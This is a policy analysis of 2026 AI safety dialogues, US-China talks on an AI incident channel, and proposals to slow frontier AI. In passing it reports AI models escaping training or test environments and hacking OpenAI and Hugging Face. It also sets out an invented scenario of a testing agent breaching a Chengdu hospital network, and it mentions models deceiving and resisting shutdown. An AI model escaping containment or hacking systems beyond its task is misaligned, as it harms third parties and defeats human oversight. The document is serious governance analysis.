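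This change has a practical advantage, because neither Washington nor Beijing wants terrorists to have such tools. NTI and CACDA's *Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity and Responsible AI-Biotechnology Innovation* (2026), from an American and a Chinese arms control organisation, had made the same appeal two months earlier. However, the change means the London text contains no demands on states' own hackers.

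The London proposals are also the most detailed in the series. Governments and developers would agree on levels of cyber capability that trigger testing and a delayed release, and write these levels into a "legal compact". Defenders would get early access so they could fix flaws. In biology, developers would filter dangerous knowledge out of the training data for open-weight models. Authorities would get early access to test the riskiest systems, under tiers like those for laboratories that handle pathogens. Companies that make DNA to order would have to screen for dangerous sequences.

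Even here, the English text and the official Chinese translation differ. In English, states should commit to "prevention efforts", and the Chinese adds that they should make those efforts together. The stakes are given as trillions of dollars and millions of lives in English, but hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives in Chinese. Those are probably slips, but the difference in how the texts define a non-state actor could matter. The English footnote covers individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities that intend to misuse AI, while the Chinese one covers actors without government authorisation. A private hacking firm working for an intelligence agency could therefore fall under the English definition but not the Chinese one.

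### The recommendations side by side

The *International AI Safety Report* makes no policy recommendations, so only the other three can be compared directly.

| | IDAIS | Singapore Consensus | World Internet Conference, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red lines | Global and verifiable | Research to define clear, usable ones | Capability thresholds set in advance |
| Testing before release | Mandatory, with legal force for advanced cyber capabilities | Better methods, especially for open weights | Yes, where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse |
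| Verification | International coordination and more research | Research, including proof built into hardware | Commitments that others can check and track |
| Incident reporting | Contingency plans, shared signs of cyberattacks | Shared reporting of serious incidents | Cross-border reporting, including near misses |
| Sharing safety research | Best practices shared between companies | Yes, where it gives rivals little advantage | Shared tools, methods and case studies |

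The three sets of texts agree most specifically on testing, and all support tests before release for the gravest dangers. The Singapore Consensus says evaluators should test open-weight models by deliberately retraining them to cause harm, then measuring what they can do. That would correct the main weakness in DeepSeek's current procedure. The Singapore Consensus also describes "double-blind" testing, in which the evaluator cannot see the model's parameters and the developer does not know the exact tests. Rivals could in principle examine each other's models this way without stealing them, though engineers still have to build efficient systems for it. But no text gives the score at which a developer must delay a release, which a law would need to specify.

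The term "red lines" has two meanings in these statements. The Beijing statement would forbid systems with certain capabilities, whereas the Shanghai statement concerns actions that AI must never take. A model that can build a cyberattack but reliably refuses to would cross the first kind of line but not the second. GLM-5.3 and several American models can build working attacks, so they have already crossed the Beijing line on cyberattacks if it is read literally, and no government responded by prohibiting them.

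The word "verification" is just as ambiguous. In the Venice statement, it meant checking whether developers and states keep their promises. The Singapore glossary defines it as showing that a system meets its specification, which is an engineering question, though the same text also discusses hardware that could prove compliance. Two delegations could therefore both endorse "verification" while one expected inspectors and the other better software tests.

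The London statement asks governments to share signs of attacks, such as the methods criminals are using. The World Internet Conference's experts also want reports of accidents and near misses, which would include a model escaping from a test environment. These reports are more useful for addressing loss of control, but companies would find them more embarrassing to share.

Calls to share safety research are easy to support because they leave the hard cases unresolved. The Singapore Consensus cites Boeing and Airbus as competitors that share safety information. But it exempts sensitive intellectual property, and a method that makes a model more reliable is often commercially valuable. Other dialogues have agreed on even less. Tsinghua CISS reports that after four rounds of talks on AI and international security in 2024 and 2025, Chinese and European experts consistently agreed on two points: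 the risks were urgent and they should keep talking.

### Do only the worried attend?

People who travel to a dialogue on AI safety usually already think AI is dangerous, so their agreement shows little about what other scientists think. The four projects also draw on many of the same people, so they do not independently confirm each other. Half of the Singapore steering committee had signed the Shanghai statement. Yao, Zhang and Russell, who co-founded IDAIS with Bengio, are senior advisers on his report. Zeng signed the first three IDAIS statements, sits on Bengio's panel and led both World Internet Conference reports.

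The organisers can answer that a statement is meant to find wording that informed people in rival countries can defend at home, not to measure opinion, so it makes sense to begin with people who take the problem seriously. Zhang Peng, Zhipu's chief executive, and Li Hang, ByteDance's head of research, also had something to lose when they signed the Beijing red lines, because their companies would have had to obey them.

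This reply justifies the method, but a signature is weak evidence of what the signatory's institution will do. Zhipu joined the Seoul commitments two months after Zhang Peng signed, then missed the deadline. Wei Kai, who directs CAICT's AI institute, signed the Shanghai statement in July 2025, and four months later CAICT gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority.

The UN selected the members of its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI differently. Candidates answered an open call, the secretary-general chose 40 of them, and the General Assembly approved the list in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer. Members serve for three years and formally represent only themselves, but the list was meant to be geographically balanced.

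China's two members on the panel are Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba Cloud, and Song Haitao of Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Neither signed any of the first four IDAIS statements. The panel also includes Ravindran, who chaired the committee that saw no need for an Indian AI law; Teresa Ludermir, a Brazilian computer scientist; and Andrei Neznamov, who led work on Russia's voluntary AI code. If this panel agreed that current models resist human control, the finding would be harder to dismiss as the view of a small group.

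However, like Bengio's report, it must assess evidence without recommending policy. IDAIS, a small, self-selected group, can demand a binding agreement, while the panels with broad official backing cannot recommend anything. This is probably because governments are more willing to approve a panel that lacks that power.

### From statements to policy

IDAIS participants have had unusually good access to Chinese officials. In 2024 they presented the red lines to senior officials in Beijing, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to IDAIS. Around the time of the Shanghai dialogue, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and signatory, met both a vice-minister of science and Chen Jining, the city's Party secretary and a Politburo member. The official accounts of Hinton's meetings mention no specific risk or promise.

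The possible influence of the red lines can be traced furthest, though only to a company's policy and not to a government's. In July 2024, four months after the Beijing statement, Zhou Bowen proposed warning lines and red lines for AI at the World AI Conference. The red lines in his laboratory's 2025 framework, to which DeepSeek's policy refers, cover deception, self-replication, cyberattacks and biological weapons, much like the Beijing list. Two of the laboratory's researchers had signed the Venice statement, which cited the Beijing lines, so the ideas could easily have reached the laboratory through them. But several Western developers had published similar frameworks by then, and Zhou could have borrowed from those.

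The link to official Chinese texts is weaker. The passages on deception and resistance to shutdown in version 3.0 of TC260's framework repeat the central claim made in Shanghai 14 months earlier, and Zhou could have brought the idea to TC260 through its working group. But TC260 attributed its examples to industry reports and did not adopt the scientists' call for red lines. If the scientists had any influence, it was only on how the framework describes the risks.

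Similar wording can also mislead. China's Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 called for shared testing platforms and "threat information sharing", much as the scientists had. But it came out the day after the Shanghai dialogue ended, so officials must have drafted it beforehand. A year later, Xi referred to loss of control, which according to DigiChina was his first known mention of that risk in AI. Specialists there doubted that Chinese leaders mean the same thing by the term as safety researchers do. The day before Xi's remark, an essay in the Party's main theory journal had used a broader idea of human control that included preserving people's own judgement.

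Outside China, Ashwini Vaishnaw is one clear case of a minister who knew the ideas but left them out of a declaration. His foreword to Bengio and colleagues' report drew attention to dangerous-capability thresholds and "if-then" commitments, under which a developer adds safeguards if a model reaches a certain ability. The New Delhi declaration of the same month contains neither. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* offers a possible explanation: in the consultations before the UN's Global Dialogue, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

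The Venice scientists had also asked for incident reporting. Two years later, American and Chinese officials discussed warning each other of serious AI incidents, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). No public document connects these discussions to the scientists' request, and by then both governments had their own reasons for holding them. The same is true of the presidents' 2024 agreement that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, which may be the best candidate for Track 2 influence. Experts in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue had discussed the idea for years beforehand, but that doesn't show that they influenced the agreement.

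No joint statement can be shown to have caused a government to adopt a rule. This is weak evidence of failure, because officials rarely credit outsiders and such influence can take a long time, while the first IDAIS statement is only three years old. The scientists' model is the manifesto that Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein issued in 1955, which led to the Pugwash conferences between Western and Soviet scientists. Participants argued for limits on missile defences in the 1960s. The Soviet premier rejected the idea when the Americans raised it in 1967, but the two countries signed a treaty in 1972, partly because of the cost of building such defences. If AI follows a similar path, the scientists' arguments will matter most once governments have their own reasons to want limits.

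## The official talks between China and the United States

By early December 2026, the American and Chinese governments had agreed to hold talks on AI and to warn each other of serious AI incidents, but they had published no rules for either. Their accounts of each meeting also differ, and it is hard to hold a government to a promise it has never acknowledged. From September 2026 on, the American accounts use President Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence" or "SI".

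| Meeting | Both governments confirm | Only the American side reports | Only the Chinese side reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | They discussed AI's risks | Concern about China's misuse of AI | A protest against American restrictions |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Nothing important | Nothing important |
| Beijing, May 2026 | They will start an official dialogue | Its aim is to keep powerful models from non-state actors | Nothing important |
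| Washington, September 2026 | They will hold an AI dialogue and set up an incident channel | They agreed to use the term "super intelligence" | Nothing important |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | They want to cooperate on AI | Humans must be involved in military decisions | Xi's call to keep AI under human control |

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department led the American team in Geneva. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's North America department, led the Chinese team. The familiar account of the meeting, in which the Chinese diplomats complained about chip controls, comes from the American side. McGuire, who led US-China AI policy at the National Security Council under President Joe Biden and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), repeats it in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*.

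China officially acknowledges that its delegation protested against American restrictions, and the meaning of that protest is disputed. McGuire takes it as evidence that Beijing sees safety talks as a way to get technology. But chip controls are an obvious subject for a Chinese official to raise at a meeting about AI, and China also sent people from its science and industry ministries and the CAC. One meeting is not enough to show that China had no interest in safety.

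The two sides made more progress six months later, when Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published this commitment, which remains their clearest agreement on AI, in nearly the same words.

However, neither country gave up anything it wanted. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) point out in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings commentary, that each side already thought the restraint was a good idea. The diplomats negotiated only when and where to announce it. The statement also leaves a lot open. For example, a president who has a few minutes to decide, and sees only an AI system's summary of the radar data, would still formally control the decision.

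### Beijing, May 2026

The governments did not formally discuss AI risks again until 2026. MacCarthy and Schonander trace the renewed talks to 7 April, when Anthropic announced its restricted Mythos Preview model. No Chinese institution was among the defenders given access, and Anthropic turned down a request from a Chinese think tank.

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. Afterwards, China's foreign ministry said the two countries had held a "constructive exchange" on AI and agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue, as Concordia AI reports in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. The ministry did not say what the dialogue would cover. The only details came from Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, who said the talks would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors and could start within four to eight weeks.

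Beijing did not confirm the aim or the timetable, and the timetable proved wrong. The two sides held their first talks on the weekend of 19 September, about 18 weeks after the summit. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that the talks took place alongside trade negotiations. Before the summit, the Chinese ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had urged the two countries to "check brakes before setting off". His phrase could cover much more than terrorists and criminals, so Bessent may have been describing only the American agenda.

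### Washington, September 2026

Xi's state visit to Washington, from 23 to 25 September, produced the first agreed mechanisms. The White House published *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) late on Friday, and China published its list on Saturday. Their passages on AI are almost identical. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both, which say the two countries would set up a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

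The American and Chinese accounts differ on the timing of the next exchange and the name for the technology. The White House promised the exchange "by November 2026", while Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives "in November". The White House also said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports the same, but the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout.

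The name "SI" matters because the two governments may not always mean the same thing by it. Researchers have long used "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, so if a Chinese official asked why Washington had not reported an accident with an ordinary AI agent, an American official could answer that it was not an "SI incident". The governments could prevent this by defining the term in one sentence.

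The two governments also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese list describes this as a memorandum between the armed forces, separate from the AI channel. An AI incident that looks like an attack would concern both channels, so the officials running them need a way to pass messages to each other.

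Neither president seems to have expected the dialogue to restrict AI development. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. On 28 September the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China was willing to continue the dialogue but also stressed the central role of the United Nations, according to Xinhua's Japanese service.

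### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him giving three versions of the agreement: humans would take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, AI could not act autonomously in "major military actions", and nobody would launch a major operation without human involvement.

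These versions would have very different effects. The first would require a person to take part in each decision to fire an automatic gun at an incoming drone. The second would probably allow the gun to fire by itself, since shooting down one drone is unlikely to count as a major action. The third concerns only the start of an operation, so a commander could approve an attack in the morning and leave drones to choose their own targets all afternoon.

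Beijing's account does not help to choose between them. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called on the two countries to guard against AI's security risks and keep it under human control, but it does not mention military decisions. Bessent may still be right about what the presidents said to each other, and Xi's words are broad enough to include weapons. But both governments published the nuclear commitment made in Lima, while only the American government has described a military commitment from Shenzhen. Until China confirms the agreement, it is best treated as an American report of a conversation.

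It is also unclear whether the dialogue planned for November took place. On 24 November, a caption to an opinion article by Gilad Abiri in Caixin still described the next session as due that month. Neither government seems to have announced a session by early December. They may have met without announcing it or postponed the session.

### The APEC leaders' text

The APEC leaders, including Trump and Xi, also adopted a joint text on 19 November. APEC calls it the Leaders' Declaration, while Xinhua calls it the *2026 APEC Leaders' Shenzhen Outlook* (2026). APEC's 21 members include China, the United States, Russia and Indonesia, but not India, Brazil or any Gulf state.

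The only sentence on AI's risks is in a paragraph about the digital economy. In the Chinese version from Xinhua, the leaders encourage members to deal with risks including data leaks, online fraud and the malicious use of AI and other emerging technologies. Elsewhere they praise an APEC AI Initiative for 2026 to 2030, support a "responsible" approach to using new technologies, and adopt a statement on how these technologies can promote jobs and prosperity.

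"Deliberate misuse" covers a criminal who uses a model to attack a bank, but not a model that attacks a bank because its developers have lost control of it. The leaders also leave each member to act alone, and APEC's commitments are non-binding. The text is useful mainly as a record of what Washington, Beijing and Moscow could all accept in November 2026, which was less than Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed in private the same day.

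### An invented test of the incident channel

The incident channel is the most concrete result of the talks, and recent events show why the two countries might need it. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of their training environment and hacked both OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) lists this among several such cases, including ones involving Google's Gemini and Moonshot's Kimi K3. Models from both countries have therefore acted outside the limits of a test.

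Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent's hacking skills on a simulated network that someone has mistakenly connected to the internet. The agent finds the connection, enters the network of a hospital in Chengdu and copies an administrator's password. The hospital's scheduling system then fails, and doctors postpone operations. Chinese investigators see an intrusion from an American address into critical infrastructure and cannot tell whether it came from a malfunctioning test or an intelligence agency.

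#### Who calls whom?

The first call has to come from the company, but no federal AI law requires the company to make it. California's SB 53 requires a report, but only to the state, and normally within 15 days. The deadline is 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. That might apply if the network belongs to a hospital, but the company may not yet know that it does.

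If the company does tell the federal government, someone there has to contact someone in China. The two governments have not said who would staff the channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent has led the talks, but the Treasury is an unlikely place to handle an urgent hacking incident. On the Chinese side, the foreign ministry could receive a diplomatic message, the national cybersecurity emergency team could help the hospital, and the Ministry of State Security would want to know whether it was an attack. Contacting the wrong agency could delay the response by hours.

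Or the hospital might notice the intrusion first. Beijing would then have to ask through the channel whether the agent was American, and Washington would need a quick way to ask every company that might be running such a test. If the agent had worked through a rented server in another country, Chinese officials might not know which government to ask.

#### What would they disclose?

The most useful warning would be short. It would give the time of the intrusion, the addresses the agent used, the systems it entered, whether it was still running and how to block it. The hospital could act on this without knowing how the company built its model.

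The hospital needs to know which software flaw the agent used so that it can keep other intruders out. But the same flaw may exist in American hospitals, and the US government might fear that Chinese hackers would use it there before anyone had fixed it. Telling Beijing what the agent did would also reveal how capable an unreleased American model is.

Chinese officials would have their own reason to be cautious, because a spy agency caught breaking into a network could use the channel to blame an escaped AI agent. The company's logs might settle the question, but they would contain commercial secrets, and a government that wanted to deceive could alter them. The warning would therefore be most believable if it arrived before the hospital had noticed anything.

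#### What remains undefined

The most obvious gap is the reporting threshold. Berkowitz (2026) writes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is not clear which incidents are serious enough to report or what notice each side owes the other. The Chengdu case would probably qualify because it disrupted medical care. It is less clear what should happen if the agent had entered the network and left without doing damage. A threshold based on harm would exclude that case, although it would reveal the same fault in the company's testing.

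The governments also haven't said what happens after a warning. The sender might have to stop the agent, send updates, or help repair the damage. The receiver might have to acknowledge the message, keep it confidential, or refrain from retaliating while the two sides establish the facts. That restraint is the main purpose of the channel, and without it, the receiver could treat a prompt warning as an admission of responsibility.

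Chinese negotiators are aware of these gaps. Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will the US and China discuss in November's AI dialogue?") is a republished October article by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV. People involved on the Chinese side told the account that time had been very short in September, so the two countries would discuss specifics in November. Yuyuan Tantian asks which incidents the two sides should report, how fast, with what information, and what should happen if one of them fails to.

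These are the right questions, but the last will be the hardest to negotiate. A country that faces a penalty for failing to report an incident will want a narrow definition of "incident". A voluntary system would probably produce more reports at first, though it would be least reliable for the most embarrassing incidents.

If a Chinese AI agent entered the computer systems of a hospital in Ohio, Beijing would also have trouble getting the information, because TC260's emergency guidelines are not binding and do not mention loss of control. It could get answers faster than Washington if it demanded them, but it would first have to know that something had happened.

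An agreed line is also useless if nobody answers it. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Regular test messages and staffing the line with working-level engineers would make silence less likely, because answering would be routine rather than a political decision.

Finally, the channel connects only China and the United States. If the hospital were in Jakarta or São Paulo, neither government would have agreed to notify anyone there. Indonesia and Brazil have as much to lose from an escaped agent, but they would depend on ordinary contacts between cybersecurity teams.

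### Did Washington warn Beijing about the encryption flaws?

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced cryptographic weaknesses that their unreleased models had found. The companies had told the US government first. There seems to be no public evidence that anyone warned Beijing, though someone may have done so confidentially.

It is unclear whether the September agreement would have required one. The models found the flaws during deliberate testing. Nothing had escaped or malfunctioned, so "incident" is an odd word for the discovery. Yet it may affect Chinese banks and hospitals more than most accidents would.

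The US government would have a strong reason to stay silent, since a warning detailed enough to help Chinese defenders could also help Chinese hackers. It could still warn China to replace certain algorithms soon without explaining how to break them. The two governments need to decide whether the channel covers dangerous discoveries as well as accidents, because AI is likely to produce many more of both.

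### Three Chinese proposals

Chinese scholars made fairly specific suggestions for the talks around the time of the May summit. They do not speak for the government, but Concordia AI thinks such views help shape the debate in China.

Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua CISS, thinks a "sweeping cooperation framework" is unrealistic. She would begin with four narrow tasks: exchanges on how to evaluate models, joint or parallel exercises, a common vocabulary, and a way to communicate about incidents. The 2026 record mostly supports her. The governments agreed in principle on an incident channel within five months, and in November Bessent said he expected exchanges on evaluation. The quarrel over "super intelligence" suggests that the two sides still need a common vocabulary. There is no sign yet of exercises, which would be an easy way to find gaps in the incident channel before a real emergency.

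Her colleague Sun Chenghao wants other nuclear powers, including Russia, Britain and France, to join the Lima statement, and China and the United States to turn it into detailed procedures for assessing and controlling risk. Sun accepts that countries will use some AI in their nuclear command systems, so he wants them to agree on red lines for its use instead of a total ban.

So far the governments have done neither. If Bessent is right about Shenzhen, they have extended the principle to conventional weapons without first working out what it means for nuclear ones. Russia would be a natural next participant, because Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin held the three countries' first summit in Shenzhen, according to *Summarizing Shenzhen* (2026) by NCUSCR, an American committee on relations with China. But the procedures seem more urgent than new signatures, because a country could join the Lima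 statement without changing anything in its command system.

Cai Cuihong, of Fudan University, argues that China and the United States can both become less secure when each seeks security through technological advantage. Her three conditions for cooperation are that exchanges be reciprocal, deal only with serious risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control, and be open to developing countries. She says China would not accept "being folded passively" into rules the United States had written alone.

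The September agreement fits Cai's first two conditions, since it gives both countries equal standing and concerns incidents. It does not fit the third, because the dialogue has only two members. Cai also warned against using AI security to justify restrictions on civilian cloud services. The American rule on rented chips took effect on the day the presidents met in Shenzhen. This disagreement did not stop the talks, but it will make Chinese officials more suspicious of American safety proposals.

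Opening the talks to dozens of countries would make it harder to discuss an unpatched flaw in confidence and to agree on a vocabulary, which the two governments have already found difficult by themselves. One solution would be for them to share the details of incidents only with each other but publish their definitions and testing methods, which Brazil or Indonesia could then adopt.

### Technical exchange or maximum pressure?

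American experts disagree about how much the talks can achieve and what would make China cooperate. MacCarthy and Schonander want a modest exchange of technical methods, with no bargaining. Specialists from both governments would meet regularly and share how they test whether AI models can help with cyberattacks or with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and whether the models could fail in ways that damage critical infrastructure. Each country would then act for its own reasons. The talks would not cover export controls, access to American models or limits on open weights.

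This approach avoids the problem of trust and needs no inspectors, because neither side relies on the other's promises. A Chinese laboratory that learns a better test for biological misuse benefits from using it, whatever American companies do. But the approach can produce only safety measures that each country already wants. It would not help when a precaution is burdensome and a company would lose ground to a foreign rival by taking it, which is when coordination matters most.

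McGuire doubts that Beijing will negotiate in good faith while it believes it can catch up. McGuire accepts a dialogue limited to safety, but would combine it with much tighter export controls, which might extend the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24. In this view, China would then fear American AI enough to want limits on both sides, and would comply for fear of being caught.

McGuire supports this with history. American and Soviet negotiators achieved nothing substantial on nuclear weapons until the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Within nine months of the crisis, they had agreed on a hotline and a partial test ban. China has never been through such a crisis with the United States. McGuire would rather create the incentive with pressure than wait for a disaster.

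Unlike the Cuban crisis, which frightened both sides, maximum pressure is meant to frighten only China. An American government with a two-year lead would have little reason to accept limits on its own companies, and China would have little reason to expect it to. Beijing might spend more on chips and espionage instead of negotiating. Still, McGuire is right that a government close to catching up is unlikely to agree to stop.

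So far, the events of 2026 fit the Brookings proposal better. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This closely matches what MacCarthy and Schonander recommended in July. But they were too cautious on one point. They thought a formal crisis mechanism with defined red lines was too much to hope for in the next phase, yet two months later the presidents agreed on at least the communication part of it.

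China accepted the incident channel without the kind of pressure McGuire wants. But the channel requires Beijing to give up almost nothing and could bring it useful warnings, so China's acceptance is little evidence of whether it would accept real limits. The November chip rule, a small test of McGuire's theory, shows that the United States can tighten controls without ending the talks, as McGuire predicted, but not that tighter controls win concessions.

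McGuire also predicted that nuclear weapons would be "a class of one", the only military use of AI the two countries would agree to restrict. The outcome in Shenzhen would disprove this if China confirmed Bessent's account and both sides applied the strictest version of it. Under the loosest version, both armed forces could keep nearly all the advantages of AI, so McGuire's prediction would hold in substance.

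The two approaches also require different negotiators. MacCarthy and Schonander want senior officials accompanied by technical experts, to avoid a repeat of the Geneva talks. So far, the most visible negotiator is a treasury secretary who handles AI together with tariffs. His seniority helps get decisions made, but combining the two issues ties the AI talks to trade, so a dispute over soybeans could delay a meeting about escaped AI agents.

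### The planned meeting in Miami

That connection could matter in mid-December, when Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time in 2026, at the G20 summit in Miami. In a report carried by AsiaOne, Reuters expected the meeting to settle tariff cuts on about $30 billion of imports in each direction and the future of the two countries' tariff truce. The report did not mention any planned agreement on AI.

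The presidents could still make progress without a new agreement. Xi could confirm the military understanding in public, and the two governments could name the offices that will answer the incident channel. India, Brazil, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and Russia are G20 members, so the Miami summit would be a convenient place to tell them whether they would get a warning too.

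## The 2026 proposals to slow frontier AI and China's reply

The official talks between China and the United States have not addressed the pace of AI development. On 12 September 2026, less than two weeks before Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that the industry should slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX, which owns xAI, responded favourably. President Trump dismissed the idea on 13 September, and China's foreign ministry did the same on 14 September.

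### Amodei's three steps

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons to slow frontier AI. The first is that since about the summer, AI systems have been helping to build their successors much faster, which is the beginning of recursive self-improvement. The second is that OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July. Amodei fears that within six to 12 months, a more capable but equally badly behaved swarm of agents could take over the whole internet. He thinks even an extra year or two to make models safe would greatly reduce the danger, but he doesn't want to stop training them.

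The plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in this order:

1. Each frontier company lets outside evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. They would need government help, partly because antitrust law may forbid competitors to coordinate in this way.
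3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, and take seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

China joins only at the third step, and it would have to cooperate while the United States continued to hold it back. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the world.

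The September plan had no unit for measuring pace. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, list three possibilities: what models can do, how companies allocate computing power, and how they divide resources between running current models and developing new ones. The choice matters because a limit on computing power would not slow a company that found a more efficient way to train. Leicht and Singer also cite a statement by nearly 1,400 employees of frontier companies, who asked for the tools to pace automated AI development. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that Anthropic endorsed the statement. But Singer warns that the science of verifying such commitments is still young.

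In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing in general. He welcomed the new incident channel with China but wanted to keep the export controls. He also rejected a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

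### OpenAI's limit on how far AI exceeds people

OpenAI at first wanted the United States to lead work on common standards. On 21 September it called on Washington to work with other countries on technical standards for frontier AI, including for recursive self-improvement, according to ChinaTechNews' *OpenAI Calls for US to Lead Global AI Standards* (2026).

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further on 30 November. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Laboratories would have to show that their safeguards work before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. Altman and Brockman argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if they could not understand it. They also wrote that they would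 rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control over the future, and that "every frontier lab should be willing to make" the same commitment (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). That would presumably include Chinese laboratories.

Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. If a model gives the words that actually come next in a text the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N, then

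perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and one that gives it one in five has a perplexity of 5. A lower score is better, so a limit could specify how far below the human score a model may go.

This measure is attractive because it gives a single number, but Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected on 4 December that it misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. An international version would also need test texts in Chinese and English that no developer had trained on, and somebody both governments trusted to keep them secret.

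A limit on capability would affect China differently from a limit on speed. Suppose Chinese models are six months behind and both countries halve their rate of progress. China would then need 12 months to reach today's American level, so its lag in months would double. Under a fixed capability limit, Chinese developers could continue until they reached it, and the American lead would disappear. OpenAI's proposal could therefore suit Beijing better than Amodei's, at least until the leading laboratory showed that its safeguards were good enough for it to pass the next limit.

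### How Beijing and Washington replied

Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun answered Amodei on 14 September. He said "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*). According to Xinhua's Russian service, the question to Guo mentioned both the slowdown and Amodei's view of China as a threat. Guo answered both together and said countries should work to make AI open, inclusive and beneficial to all. He did not say whether China would accept a slowdown on other terms.

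The state-run newspaper Global Times described the essay as "packed with containment provisions targeting China" and called it a "Cold War playbook", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). That week Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, told a defence forum in Beijing that the two countries increasingly needed to cooperate on AI. Cui no longer speaks for the government, but he is unlikely to have said this at an official forum if the government had ruled out cooperation.

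Chinese experts also rejected the calls to slow down, saying innovation should continue alongside safety measures and global cooperation (Kanchwala, 2026, *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*). They don't speak for every Chinese scientist, since Zeng Yi signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause. No large Chinese developer seems to have endorsed the American proposals. Zhipu wants its next model to train itself, which is close to what Amodei most wants to slow down.

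Trump objected that America might lose, saying on 13 September that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that on the morning of his summit with Xi, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Hours later, Xi, standing beside him, said that AI's development must always be under human control. The two men could both be right about China's position, because Beijing can reject a slowdown and still want rules.

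The White House has not opposed every part of Amodei's plan. According to Amodei, the White House's Accord on Super Intelligence recommended industry-wide steps similar to embedded evaluators. Trump mainly objects to the loss of speed, and Leavy (2026) agrees with him in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

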